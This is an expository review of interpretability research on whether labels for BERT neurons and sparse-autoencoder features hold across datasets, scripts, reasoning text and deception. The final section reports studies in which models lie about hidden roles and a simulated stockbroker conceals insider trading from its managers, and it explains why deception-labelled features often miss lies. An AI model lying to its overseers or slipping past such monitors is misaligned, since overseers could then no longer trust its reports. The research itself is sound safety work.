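Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that the model's last layer computes for a marker at the start, a common way to summarise the whole sentence. They call each of these numbers a neuron, and they could look up the sentences with the highest values for any neuron.

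| Dataset | Sentences | What the published top sentences for neuron 221 have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | They report an event and begin with its date |
| A random sample of Wikipedia | 203,736 | No examples published |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

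Someone who saw only the Quora sentences would probably have labelled the neuron "song titles". The Wikipedia passages don't involve songs, and the sentences from novels don't involve songs or dates. Even in the Quora sentences, the neuron may be responding to quotation marks rather than song titles. All three published questions contain doubled quotation marks, probably a result of how the file was stored, and the paper mentions several neurons whose top sentences shared nested quotation marks.

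Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether neuron 221 was unusual by having people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, the sentences that most activated a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons), or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

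| Set of ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

Most neurons had a clear pattern within a dataset, but it often changed from one dataset to the next. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, though the sample was small. The paper reports 25 neurons, but its counts for the separate datasets also add up to 25, so some neurons seem to be counted several times and there may be as few as eight different ones.

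The random directions are a bigger problem for labelling than neuron 221. Nobody trained or chose them to represent anything, yet their top sentences shared a pattern as often as those of real neurons. A clear pattern among ten top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a unit of this kind has its own meaning.

### Why each dataset gave a different pattern

This is partly because the datasets are very different. A simple linear classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only the 768 numbers with which BERT represents the sentence. Each dataset's sentences occupy their own region of the space of possible representations, so the top sentences from Quora and from Wikipedia need not resemble each other.

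The "song titles" label for neuron 221 could still be right if the top sentences from other datasets activate the neuron only weakly. Every dataset has ten top sentences for any neuron, even if it contains nothing that the neuron responds to, so the top ten from a dataset with no questions about songs might all have low activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top-ten activations of every neuron for each pair of datasets and found that the two ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In those cases neither dataset's top sentences are clearly stronger, so this defence of the label fails. It could hold in some of the other 62%, where all ten sentences from one dataset activate the neuron more strongly than any of the ten from the other. The paper doesn't give the activations of neuron 221's sentences.

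The paper distinguishes three ways in which BERT could represent a concept:

- A *global* concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences that express the concept.
- A *dataset-level* concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
- A *local* concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics, for example, may lie close together without there being any direction along which mathematics becomes more common.

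Only a global concept would justify a label that names it without mentioning the dataset. To look for directions, the researchers sorted each dataset's sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often a given word appeared in each. If the count rose or fell steadily through all five groups, they took the neuron to follow that word in that dataset. Five different counts in random order would do so with probability

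$$\frac{2}{5!} = \frac{2}{120} \approx 1.7\%$$

The test covered 915 words that were common in all four datasets. In any one dataset, 23–30% of word–neuron pairs showed a steady trend, far more than chance would produce. Only 1.9% showed one in all four, so most trends were specific to some of the datasets. Some global directions do seem to exist, though, because multiplying the four rates gives only about 0.5%, the share expected if trends in different datasets were unrelated. The tokens with the most consistent trends were mostly ordinary, such as a quotation mark, "can", "is" and "she".

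To test for local concepts, the researchers compared the distances between a neuron's top ten sentences with the distances from each sentence to its nearest neighbours in the whole dataset. If the ten sentences came from one tight cluster, the two sets of distances would be similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average overlap was 0.026 for groups of sentences with a pattern and 0.010 for groups without one. The difference is statistically significant, and the paper concludes that the patterns come mainly from local clusters. Since both numbers are close to zero, it seems safer to say only that clusters contribute to the patterns.

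A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all the top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. A labeller that read the same few sentences for many neurons could easily give them all the same label. But these sentences do not explain the changing patterns, which persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of sentences. Some patterns may have come from the six annotators, who averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set.

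The right label for neuron 221 depends on whether its patterns reflect global directions or local clusters. If the neuron combines several global concepts, "songs, opening dates or taking something out" would be clumsy but roughly right, and putting a song title into an encyclopedia-style sentence should raise its activation. If its top sentences only happen to come from a different cluster in each dataset, adding the title should have no consistent effect, and even a label listing all the patterns would fail on a fifth dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not run this test, and they suspected that both explanations play a part.

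### Whether SAE features change meaning too

SAE features should be less prone to this problem than BERT's neurons, because a feature has a value of zero on most text. If a corpus doesn't contain the feature's concept, the feature may never fire on it, so there is no misleading top ten to read. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested 300 random features from an SAE on the small model Pythia-160M on four corpora, which were the Pile, Wikipedia, general web text and computer code. Of these features, 258 fired at least once on the Pile, a large and mostly English collection of text on which the SAE was trained. Only 215 fired on Wikipedia, and 190 fired on all four corpora. Paulo and colleagues also found that many features fired less on another web corpus than on the Pile, but that the ones that did fire were about as easy to interpret.

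*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also reports scores for labels that a language model wrote for the 190 shared features, using each corpus separately. Consistency was measured by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It would be 1 if every feature kept the same score across corpora, but it was 0.03 for simulation and 0.15 for detection. A feature whose label scores well on the Pile may therefore get a poor score on Wikipedia.

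Much of this disagreement probably doesn't come from the change of corpus. The correlations were just as low, at −0.02 and 0.18, when the researchers kept to the Pile and only gave the labeller a different ten examples. The labels written from different corpora were also similar when compared with a sentence encoder. This is a coarse test for short labels, but it gives no sign that the features commonly change meaning as neuron 221 did.

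Evidence on particular concepts is mixed. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a Llama 3.1 8B feature that fires when the model is about to write a specific number or date that is probably made up. The researchers found this meaning in a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, then looked at the feature's top examples in 10,000 user conversations with chatbots. The meaning still fitted those examples, including a medical dialogue and a German text about telecoms. But this is one feature, and its top examples wouldn't include made-up numbers on which it failed to fire.

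*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered, using several datasets. The researchers found good features for each kind of question, but these did not work reliably on the other kinds. Linear probes did better than the features on the kind of question they were fitted to, but their performance on other kinds also varied widely. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from how the model represents answerability, not from the tool used to read it.

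### The same sentences in two scripts

A new dataset usually differs from the old one in topic, style and vocabulary at once, so a label that fails on it could have failed for many reasons. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, avoided this problem by using Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A simple program can convert one into the other without losing information, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in alphabet. A feature that really responds to diseases, for example, should respond equally to both.

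The study starts from 300 English sentences, about 100 each from news, instructional texts and travel guides, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. The Serbian appears in both Latin and Cyrillic script, so each sentence has four versions. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded every sentence, and two native speakers per language checked whether the new wording kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96% of the English rewordings unchanged, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest, usually by changing one to three words. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length. The originals, rewordings and unrelated sentences, each in four versions, came to 3,600 texts.

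Karne ran them through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. Before looking at any labels, he compared whole sets of active features by dividing the number active on both texts by the number active on at least one. This ratio averaged 0.73 for the same Serbian sentence in its two scripts, 0.50 for Serbian and Russian versions in Cyrillic, and 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian rewording of it, which share neither language, alphabet nor wording. It averaged only 0.13 for English and unrelated Russian sentences, so many features seem to respond to meaning.

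He then tested the labels in four steps:

1. For each sentence, he took the features that fired on both the English original and the Russian rewording, because these probably respond to what the sentence is about.
2. He looked up their labels on Neuronpedia for the four layers where the site provides them.
3. A language model removed features whose labels described spelling, formatting or a particular language, which was about a third of the total.
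4. For each remaining pair of feature and sentence, he checked whether the feature also fired on the other versions of that sentence.

The miss rate for a version such as Serbian Cyrillic is the share of the remaining pairs in which the feature is inactive on that version. Layer 53 had 1,392 pairs from 555 features.

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate ÷ Latin rate |
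|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 16, the alphabet makes no detectable difference. By layer 53, the features miss about a quarter of the sentences in Serbian Latin and more than a third in Serbian Cyrillic. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the Cyrillic miss rate to the Latin one is 1.23 to 1.48. Karne also found the gap in every topic examined separately, from travel to politics.

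Most of the features still work in Serbian most of the time. At layer 53, they were inactive on about 95% of unrelated sentences in every language. They were active on 65% of the matching sentences in Cyrillic. Individual features can fail in either alphabet. One labelled "musical instruments" is inactive only on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about how to move a violin bow, and one labelled "diseases and conditions" is inactive only on the Latin version of a sentence about infectious diseases.

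### How much of the gap is real

The large difference between English and Serbian is partly a result of how Karne chose the features. For example, features might each have an 80% chance of firing on a given sentence in each of English, Russian and Serbian, independently of the other languages and regardless of rewording. If a researcher kept only the cases where a feature fired in both English and Russian, the miss rate would be 0% for those two languages and 20% for Serbian, although the features are equally reliable in all three. Karne acknowledges this effect and treats the gap between the languages as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem, because he used neither version to choose the features.

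The study is also limited because it recorded features only at the last token of each sentence. A feature for musical instruments might fire on the word for "bow" but be inactive by the final full stop, which would count as a miss. Karne chose the last token because averaging over all tokens, or taking the highest value, separated related sentences from unrelated ones less cleanly. An auditor who checks every token might find fewer misses than the table shows.

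The results were nearly the same with labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. At layer 53, the ratio between the scripts was 1.35 with Claude's labels and 1.36 with Gemini's. The test was bound to give similar results, because the labels only decide which features stay in the pool. They don't affect whether a feature fires on a sentence, and removing the filter altogether hardly changed the ratios. Karne nevertheless takes the similarity as a sign that the fault lies in the features and not in either labeller.

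The miss rate also doesn't measure whether the label fits the sentence. Karne checked this by hand for 60 misses. He judged that 92% of the labels at least partly described their feature's top examples, but that the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic one. Going by the label, it shouldn't have fired on any of them.

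Multiplying the miss rates by 0.58 to correct for this would be wrong, because nobody checked how often the concept was present in the sentences on which the features did fire in Serbian. If it was present in 58% of those too, the miss rate for sentences that really fit the label would be the same as in the table.

Most of these labels are therefore accurate for the texts they came from, but they apply to a narrower range of texts than a reader would assume. The label "song titles" for neuron 221 is worse, because the neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset and the label would have misled people even in English. A label such as "diseases and conditions" mainly misleads someone who concludes that a Serbian text isn't about diseases because the feature is inactive on it. The hand check suggests that the Serbian study also includes some cases closer to neuron 221, where the label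 names only part of what makes the feature fire.

Karne attributes the gap to differences in how much text the model was trained on in each language and script. English makes up 40–45% of the pages in a large public collection of web text, Russian 6–7%, and Serbian 0.2–0.27%. By a 2016 estimate, about 70% of Serbian online is in the Latin alphabet. The rarer the text, the higher the miss rate. Results from smaller models also fit the explanation, since a larger model probably learns rare forms of text better. At similarly late layers, and with Gemini's labels, the average miss rate for Serbian was 54% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, 33% in the 12-billion version and 26% in the 27-billion version. But this pattern comes from four kinds of text and three models, and Karne did not vary the training data.

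The way the model splits words into tokens could also contribute. Gemma uses about 2.3 tokens per word for Serbian Cyrillic, 2.0 for Serbian Latin and 1.2 for English. Karne found that differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in how much the active features of the two scripts overlapped. That check covered all active features and averaged over all layers, so it is only indirect evidence about the misses at layer 53.

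When one of these features fails to fire, a related feature may fire in its place, as happens in feature absorption, so the model may still represent the disease in the Serbian sentence. Karne did not look for such features. The label tests also covered only one family of models and labels from one directory. He repeated the comparison of feature sets on Llama 3.1 8B, with similar results, but did not repeat the label tests.

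### What a labeller would need to read

The source of the examples can vary even between versions of the same model. For some SAEs on Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia lists 392,802 passages of 256 tokens from the Pile, or about 100 million tokens. For an SAE on the version trained to follow instructions, it lists chatbot conversations. A reader comparing labels for the two versions could mistake a difference between the corpora for a difference between the models. The checklist in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* includes the name, size and subject matter of the corpus, which would at least help readers see that the corpora differ.

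A larger sample of the same kind would not help much with rare languages. Suppose that 0.25% of the snippets that activate a feature are Serbian, roughly the language's share of the web. The chance that a labeller reading 40 of them sees at least one in Serbian is

$$1-(1-0.0025)^{40} \approx 9.5\%$$

For Serbian Cyrillic, at 30% of that share, the chance is about 3%. It may be lower still if the researchers choose the top-activating snippets, because a feature that often fails to activate on Serbian text may also activate more weakly when it does.

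Combining several corpora and taking the top examples has a similar weakness. In the BERT experiment, all ten top sentences from one dataset often had higher activations than any from another, so a combined top ten would have excluded the dataset with lower activations. The labeller needs a set of examples from each source, with the sources named. For neuron 221, it would then have been given the questions about songs, the dated events and the people emptying their pockets together, and would have been unlikely to choose the label "song titles".

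Karne suggests drawing examples from several languages, though he hasn't tested whether this gives better labels. Using several languages seems affordable. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) took examples from 15 languages and used GPT-4.1 to label 540 features. The whole process cost about $50, including $5 for writing the labels.

A labeller who sees only examples that activate the feature won't notice that it works less well in Serbian. To find this out, the labeller would need translations of the same sentences with the feature's activations, including the zeros. Karne's 300 sentences could be used for this, but only for the topics they cover, and no collection will cover every language and kind of text. A label could instead state where it has been checked, for example "diseases, in English and Russian news and travel writing".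 An auditor who wants to monitor Serbian conversations would then know to test the feature on them first.

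## "Reasoning" features that respond to particular words

Karne could convert a Serbian sentence to another alphabet without changing its meaning, but it is harder to separate reasoning from the words people use when they reason. People and language models both tend to write "first", "so" and "therefore" when working through a problem. A feature that fires on worked solutions may respond to the reasoning or only to these words, and "step-by-step reasoning" would look like a good label in either case.

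### How researchers looked for reasoning features

Researchers usually look for "reasoning" features by comparing two collections of text. One contains chains of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the other contains direct answers or ordinary prose. They run both through a model and its SAE and select the features that are much more active on the chains of thought.

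Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from the words themselves. They compared the writing of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, with formal solutions to the same problems. From the words that DeepSeek-R1 used much more often, they chose ten that they associated with uncertainty, reflection or exploring alternatives. They then scored each feature:

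$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = R_i\,H_i^{0.7} - O_i$$

Here $R_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the SAE's average activation near the ten words, from two tokens before to three after, and $O_i$ is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words, on a scale from 0 to 1. A feature that fires near only one of them has an $H_i$ of 0 and can't score above zero, but a feature that only detects all ten words can score very well. The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring of the 65,536 features and kept 46 whose activity seemed to match uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

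Neither method can separate reasoning from its vocabulary, because both rely on texts in which the two occur together. There are four possible combinations:

| | With the usual words | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | "First, I need to divide 9 by 3, so each friend gets 3." | "Nine cookies among three friends makes three each." |
| No reasoning | "First, I need to wipe the table." | "Paris is the capital of France." |

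Comparing chains of thought with ordinary prose mostly compares the top left of this table with the bottom right. A feature for reasoning and a feature for "First, I need to" would both fire on the top-left text and not on the bottom-right text. They would behave differently only in the other two cells, which contain reasoning without the phrase and the phrase without reasoning.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features on those two kinds. To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a feature had to meet three conditions. It had to fire on reasoning about many subjects and much less on other text, not fire merely because a text contains phrases typical of reasoning, and keep firing when the reasoning is reworded without changing its logic.

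They took chains of thought from two datasets: s1K, which consists of hard mathematics problems, and General Inquiry, which covers many subjects. Ordinary text came from the Pile. They used 1,000 texts from each source, cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average for reasoning texts and the average for ordinary ones, in standard deviations:

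$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}}-\bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation within the two groups, pooled. Up to 100 of the highest-ranked features became candidates in each setting, meaning each combination of model, layer and dataset.

These candidates did not separate reasoning from ordinary text especially well. In one setting their average AUC was 0.67, so a typical candidate activated more strongly on a chain of thought than on an ordinary text only about two times in three. The choice of dataset also affected which features became candidates. For the same layer of the same Gemma 3 model, the lists from s1K and General Inquiry shared only 11 to 32 features, although a feature for reasoning in general should appear on both.

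### Inserting a feature's favourite tokens

In the first test, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which each candidate feature was most active in the chains of thought. They inserted a few of these into 500 ordinary texts without reasoning and compared the feature's activation with its activation on 500 unaltered texts. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as placing three tokens at the start, scattering them or replacing random words. They then classified each feature by its largest effect. They called a feature "token-driven" if the effect was at least 0.8 standard deviations, "partially token-driven" if it was 0.5 to 0.8, and "weakly token-driven" if it was 0.2 to 0.5. They called features with smaller or statistically unclear effects "context-dependent".

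| Model and dataset | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, s1K | 53% | 13% | 19% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 12B, General Inquiry | 56% | 14% | 20% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 4B, s1K | 47% | 19% | 20% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 4B, General Inquiry | 49% | 18% | 19% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, s1K | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, General Inquiry | 25% | 14% | 20% | 41% |
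| Llama 3.1 8B, s1K | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, General Inquiry | 26% | 17% | 24% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B, s1K | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B, General Inquiry | 6% | 4% | 33% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 2B, s1K | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B, General Inquiry | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

The Gemma 3 rows combine three layers. Both the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek rows use counts from the paper's first version, from January 2026. In that version, 59–94% of candidates responded at least weakly to the inserted tokens. In the later version, for the ICML conference, the range is 45–90% for the same 14 settings. Both ranges exclude the Gemma 2 models, where the share was 43–56%.

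These totals count weak and strong effects equally. If activations followed bell curves, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would leave the curves for altered and unaltered texts overlapping by 92%, so calling such a feature a word detector would be an exaggeration. When only strong effects are counted, inserted tokens account for about half of the Gemma 3 candidates and very few of the Gemma 2 ones.

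The strong effects are still hard to dismiss. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token text, yet across the 14 main settings the best way of inserting tokens raised activation by 0.97 standard deviations on average. That exceeds the average difference of 0.84 between chains of thought and ordinary text, which had made these features candidates.

Raw activations from one layer of Gemma 3 12B give a less clear result. The candidates' mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on chains of thought, so the inserted tokens accounted for 94% of the increase. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the tokens accounted for only 36% of the increase in the median. A few very active features or texts probably dominate the means.

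### Counterexamples written by a language model

A feature that doesn't respond to a few inserted tokens may still respond to a longer phrase or a style of writing. For the second test, Ma and colleagues took up to 20 context-dependent features from each setting. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the tokens most associated with each feature, along with some chains of thought that activated it, and asked it to propose what pattern the feature detects. Gemini then wrote five texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and five that had reasoning but not the pattern.

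The researchers ran these texts through the model being studied. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the highest-activating chain of thought. A text with reasoning counted as a false negative if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini could revise its hypothesis and try again for up to ten rounds, and the search stopped once it had found three false positives and three false negatives.

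None of the 248 features tested in the ICML version met the conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. The January version tested 196 features, and Gemini classified 177 of them as confounds with high confidence.

In one of the simplest cases, feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B fired on the word "I" in "First, I need to" when a chain of thought went on to divide nine cookies among three friends. It fired just as strongly when the speaker needed to wipe crumbs off a table. When Gemini rewrote the cookie problem without the phrase but kept the division and the answer, the feature did not fire.

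Feature 1123 responds to a more elaborate style, in which a first-person narrator recounts steps in order and adds adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". It fired on a passage about stocking an office break room with coffee beans, but not on a plain solution to a word problem about giving away four of seven stickers. An automatic labeller could easily have called either feature "step-by-step problem solving", because both fire on chains of thought that fit that description.

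### Whether any feature could pass

A search for counterexamples is bound to be hard on a feature, because it ends in rejection after three failures of each kind, however many texts the feature gets right. With ten rounds, Gemini can write 50 texts of each kind. Suppose that a feature gives the wrong response to 10% of them. The chance of at least three failures among 50 independent texts is

$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{50}{j}\,0.1^{j}\,0.9^{50-j}\approx 0.89$$

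and the chance of finding three of both kinds is about $0.89^2 \approx 0.79$. A feature that was right about 90% of texts designed to fool it would therefore usually fail, although many people would be happy with its label.

The tested features did much worse than that. Ma and colleagues report that three quarters of the searches ended within two rounds, after at most ten texts of each kind. A feature with a 10% failure rate would fail that quickly less than 1% of the time, so the strictness of the test doesn't explain most of the rejections. The researchers tested only candidate reasoning features. Running the same search on features whose meaning is well established would show what result to expect from a good feature.

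The counterexamples are sometimes doubtful. Ma and colleagues include planning in their definition of reasoning, yet one text that counts as free of reasoning describes someone working out whether a car's tyres need air by looking up the recommended pressure and deciding which tyre looks low. That seems at least as much like reasoning as dividing nine cookies by three. Conversely, some of the supposed reasoning texts seem to contain no reasoning. One states that ethical risks in AI are greatest during data collection, without any steps leading to that conclusion. The examples for features 4010 and 1123 are much clearer.

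Cutting every text to 64 tokens also limits the result. A chain of thought often begins by restating the problem and announcing a plan, so the comparison favours features for phrases such as "First, I need to". A feature that fires when a model finds a mistake halfway through a long solution would be unlikely to become a candidate.

In both tests the model processes text that someone else has written, so it may read "nine divided by three is three" without doing the division. A feature that matters when the model works out its own answer could be inactive on such text. This possibility makes the false negatives less conclusive, but it doesn't justify the label "reasoning" for a feature that fires on text about wiping a table.

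### Why an SAE might keep the words and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity favours a feature for the cue words. In their simplified model, activity on a reasoning text has two parts. The cue has strength $a$ and always points in the same direction. The rest of the reasoning has total size $b$, but it varies from text to text and is spread evenly over $m$ other directions. The SAE already has a feature for every direction.

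With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$, the best activation for each feature is its ideal value reduced by $\lambda/2$, or zero if the value is smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of $a-\lambda/2$. Each of the other directions typically has a value of only about $b/\sqrt{m}$, so when $m$ is large, nearly all of them fall to zero. The expected share of the rest's squared size that survives is at most

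$$\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. With $a=b=1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $m=100$, the SAE keeps 56% of the cue's squared size and at most 1.4% of the rest's. The paper proves a similar result for SAEs that keep only the largest activations.

This differs from feature absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over the missing information, because here the SAE fails to reconstruct that information at all. The argument depends on the calculation's unproven assumption that reasoning is spread thinly over many directions. If some part of reasoning had a stable direction of its own, the SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps the cue.

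### Features that trigger a word can still affect reasoning

A feature that responds to a cue word may still play a role in reasoning. A model that has just written "wait" may recheck its work, so a feature that makes "wait" more likely could improve its answers. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put "wait" in place of the marker that ends a model's thinking, and the model's accuracy on competition problems rose substantially.

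Galichin and colleagues' steering results may have a similar explanation. They added a feature's direction, scaled to twice the feature's highest activation, to the activity of the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Six of the seven features they report raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, and most of the six also made the model write longer chains of thought. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where one feature raised the score from 53.3% to 66.7%, which is four more correct answers out of 30.

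In a first trial on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, only nine of the 46 features improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, and eight lowered it by up to four points. The researchers chose the nine best features for the full evaluation, along with one that shortened the answers. The final gains on MATH-500, of up to 2.2 points, may therefore be partly due to this selection. The AIME result doesn't have that problem, but AIME is a small test.

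Ma and colleagues steered three features in Gemma 3 12B with the same formula and strength, and none improved accuracy. Steering one feature cut the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among four answers would give about 25%, so the intervention probably disrupted the model's output in general. Their description of the effects as minimal changes or slight degradations is therefore too mild. Because the experiment used a different model and only three features, it is weak evidence about whether Galichin and colleagues' gains are real.

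Galichin and colleagues' other main evidence is about when the features appear. They started with an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that the DeepSeek reasoning model was made from, and retrained the SAE in stages. None of their 46 features was present at the start. Only 4% appeared after training on chains of thought with the original model, and none after training on ordinary text with the reasoning model. With both the reasoning model and the chains of thought, 51–60% appeared. If the features only detected words, one might expect the original model to have them too, since it read the same words.

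The comparison counts a feature as present only if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in the new SAE. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have rotated the model's representations. A detector for "wait" could then exist in both models and still look new. An SAE trained on the reasoning model with ordinary text could also lack such features simply because that text contains few of the relevant passages. The results could therefore reflect a change in how the model represents reasoning or in how it represents the words.

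The critique also leaves open whether these 46 features represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE for the DeepSeek model but chose their own candidates from it by Cohen's $d$, so they may have tested few of the 46. Galichin and colleagues' study first appeared in 2025, before the critique, and contains no reply to it. Ma and colleagues say that their results don't show that SAEs can't represent reasoning, which may be spread over many features or share a feature with a cue word.

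*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) makes practical use of the link between features and words. Its method first selects features that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, which removes over 99% of the dictionary, and then ranks the remaining features by how well they control the strategy. Switching strategies in this way could move a model from a wrong path to a right one, and accuracy rose by seven percentage points. This use doesn't depend much on whether a feature represents the strategy or only triggers its first word, but an accurate label would list the words the feature promotes.

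*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a feature that separated two classes of examples. The feature fires on words such as "think", "remember" and "must", but also on common function words. The paper interprets it as a feature for procedural and evaluative language, but calls this interpretation suggestive and doesn't claim that the feature causes reasoning.

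### Texts that separate a concept from its vocabulary

A "reasoning" label for feature 4010 would have the same fault as the "remorse" label for the invented "sorry" feature, and examining more chains of thought would be just as unlikely to expose it. A feature labelled "deception" could likewise just respond to words such as "lie" and "secret".

To decide between the labels "step-by-step reasoning" and "the phrase 'First, I need to'", we need both text that has the phrase without the reasoning and text that has the reasoning without the phrase. The table-wiping text shows that the phrase is enough to activate feature 4010, but the feature could also respond to reasoning. The reworded cookie problem is evidence against that, because the feature stays inactive when the reasoning is present without the phrase.

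A language model can write such texts for reasoning in seconds. Deciding what belongs in each group is harder. People will agree that wiping a table is not reasoning, but they may disagree about checking the tyres, and the result of the test depends on how the researchers classify cases like that.

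## "Deception" features tested while a model lies

A convincing lie rarely contains words such as "lie" or "secret", so a feature that responds to those words could stay inactive while a model lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features labelled "deception" activate when a model lies. The test was a game in which a player with a hidden role has to say which side it is on, so false answers are easy to recognise. All 38 models lied at least once, although each played only 2 to 30 games.

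### Features that stayed inactive during lies

The researchers first examined Google's Gemma 2, using an SAE with about 16,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. To find candidate features, they searched the labels, as an auditor might, for words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". They then checked which candidates fired on the lies.

Four of the five features named in the main text were inactive on most of the lies. Their labels were "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". These features were also inactive on some examples from an earlier study, in which a simulated stockbroker hides from its managers that it traded on inside information. Only feature 5665, labelled "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably.

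The paper gives no activation rates, so "most" could mean 60% of the lies or 95%. An appendix describes the features for betrayal and political falsehoods as "consistently flagged". This probably means that the keyword search flagged them, since the main text counts both as dormant.

More importantly, the paper does not compare the lies with honest answers from the same game. Feature 5665 might fire on both, because the whole game is about hidden roles. If so, the feature would not help tell a lie from the truth.

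### Steering more than 100 features

For the steering experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues switched to Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE from the company Goodfire, whose dashboard lets users turn features up or down. They hand-picked over 100 features with labels about deception, dishonesty, scheming, identity and related subjects. They tried settings from −1 (strongest suppression) to +1 (strongest amplification). The model generally kept lying about its role. For example, it lied whether the feature labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1.

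Steering did work on other subjects. Using features such as "Bananas and banana-related concepts", the researchers could stop the model from mentioning the things named in the labels, so the dashboard was not simply broken. But keeping a model off a topic is probably easier than making it tell the truth, and this success doesn't show that steering should also work on lies.

An appendix lists three exceptions:

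- Suppressing three features at once, as far as possible, occasionally stopped the lying but made the text much less coherent.
- Amplifying "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that resembled public apologies.
- Amplifying "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts that did not otherwise lead to lies.

Someone looking for a way to make a model confess would be unlikely to choose a feature labelled as being about articles and linking words. That label may describe the texts that activate the feature, but not how the feature affects the output. The feature about people falling for trickery did affect lying, however, so we can't conclude that the labels were unrelated to the behaviour.

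DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary and acknowledge that they ran too few trials to draw statistical conclusions about most models. They also note that some features that made the output incoherent may have been involved in lying. If lying and playing the game depend on the same features, suppressing them would disrupt both.

### Why a "deception" feature might miss a lie

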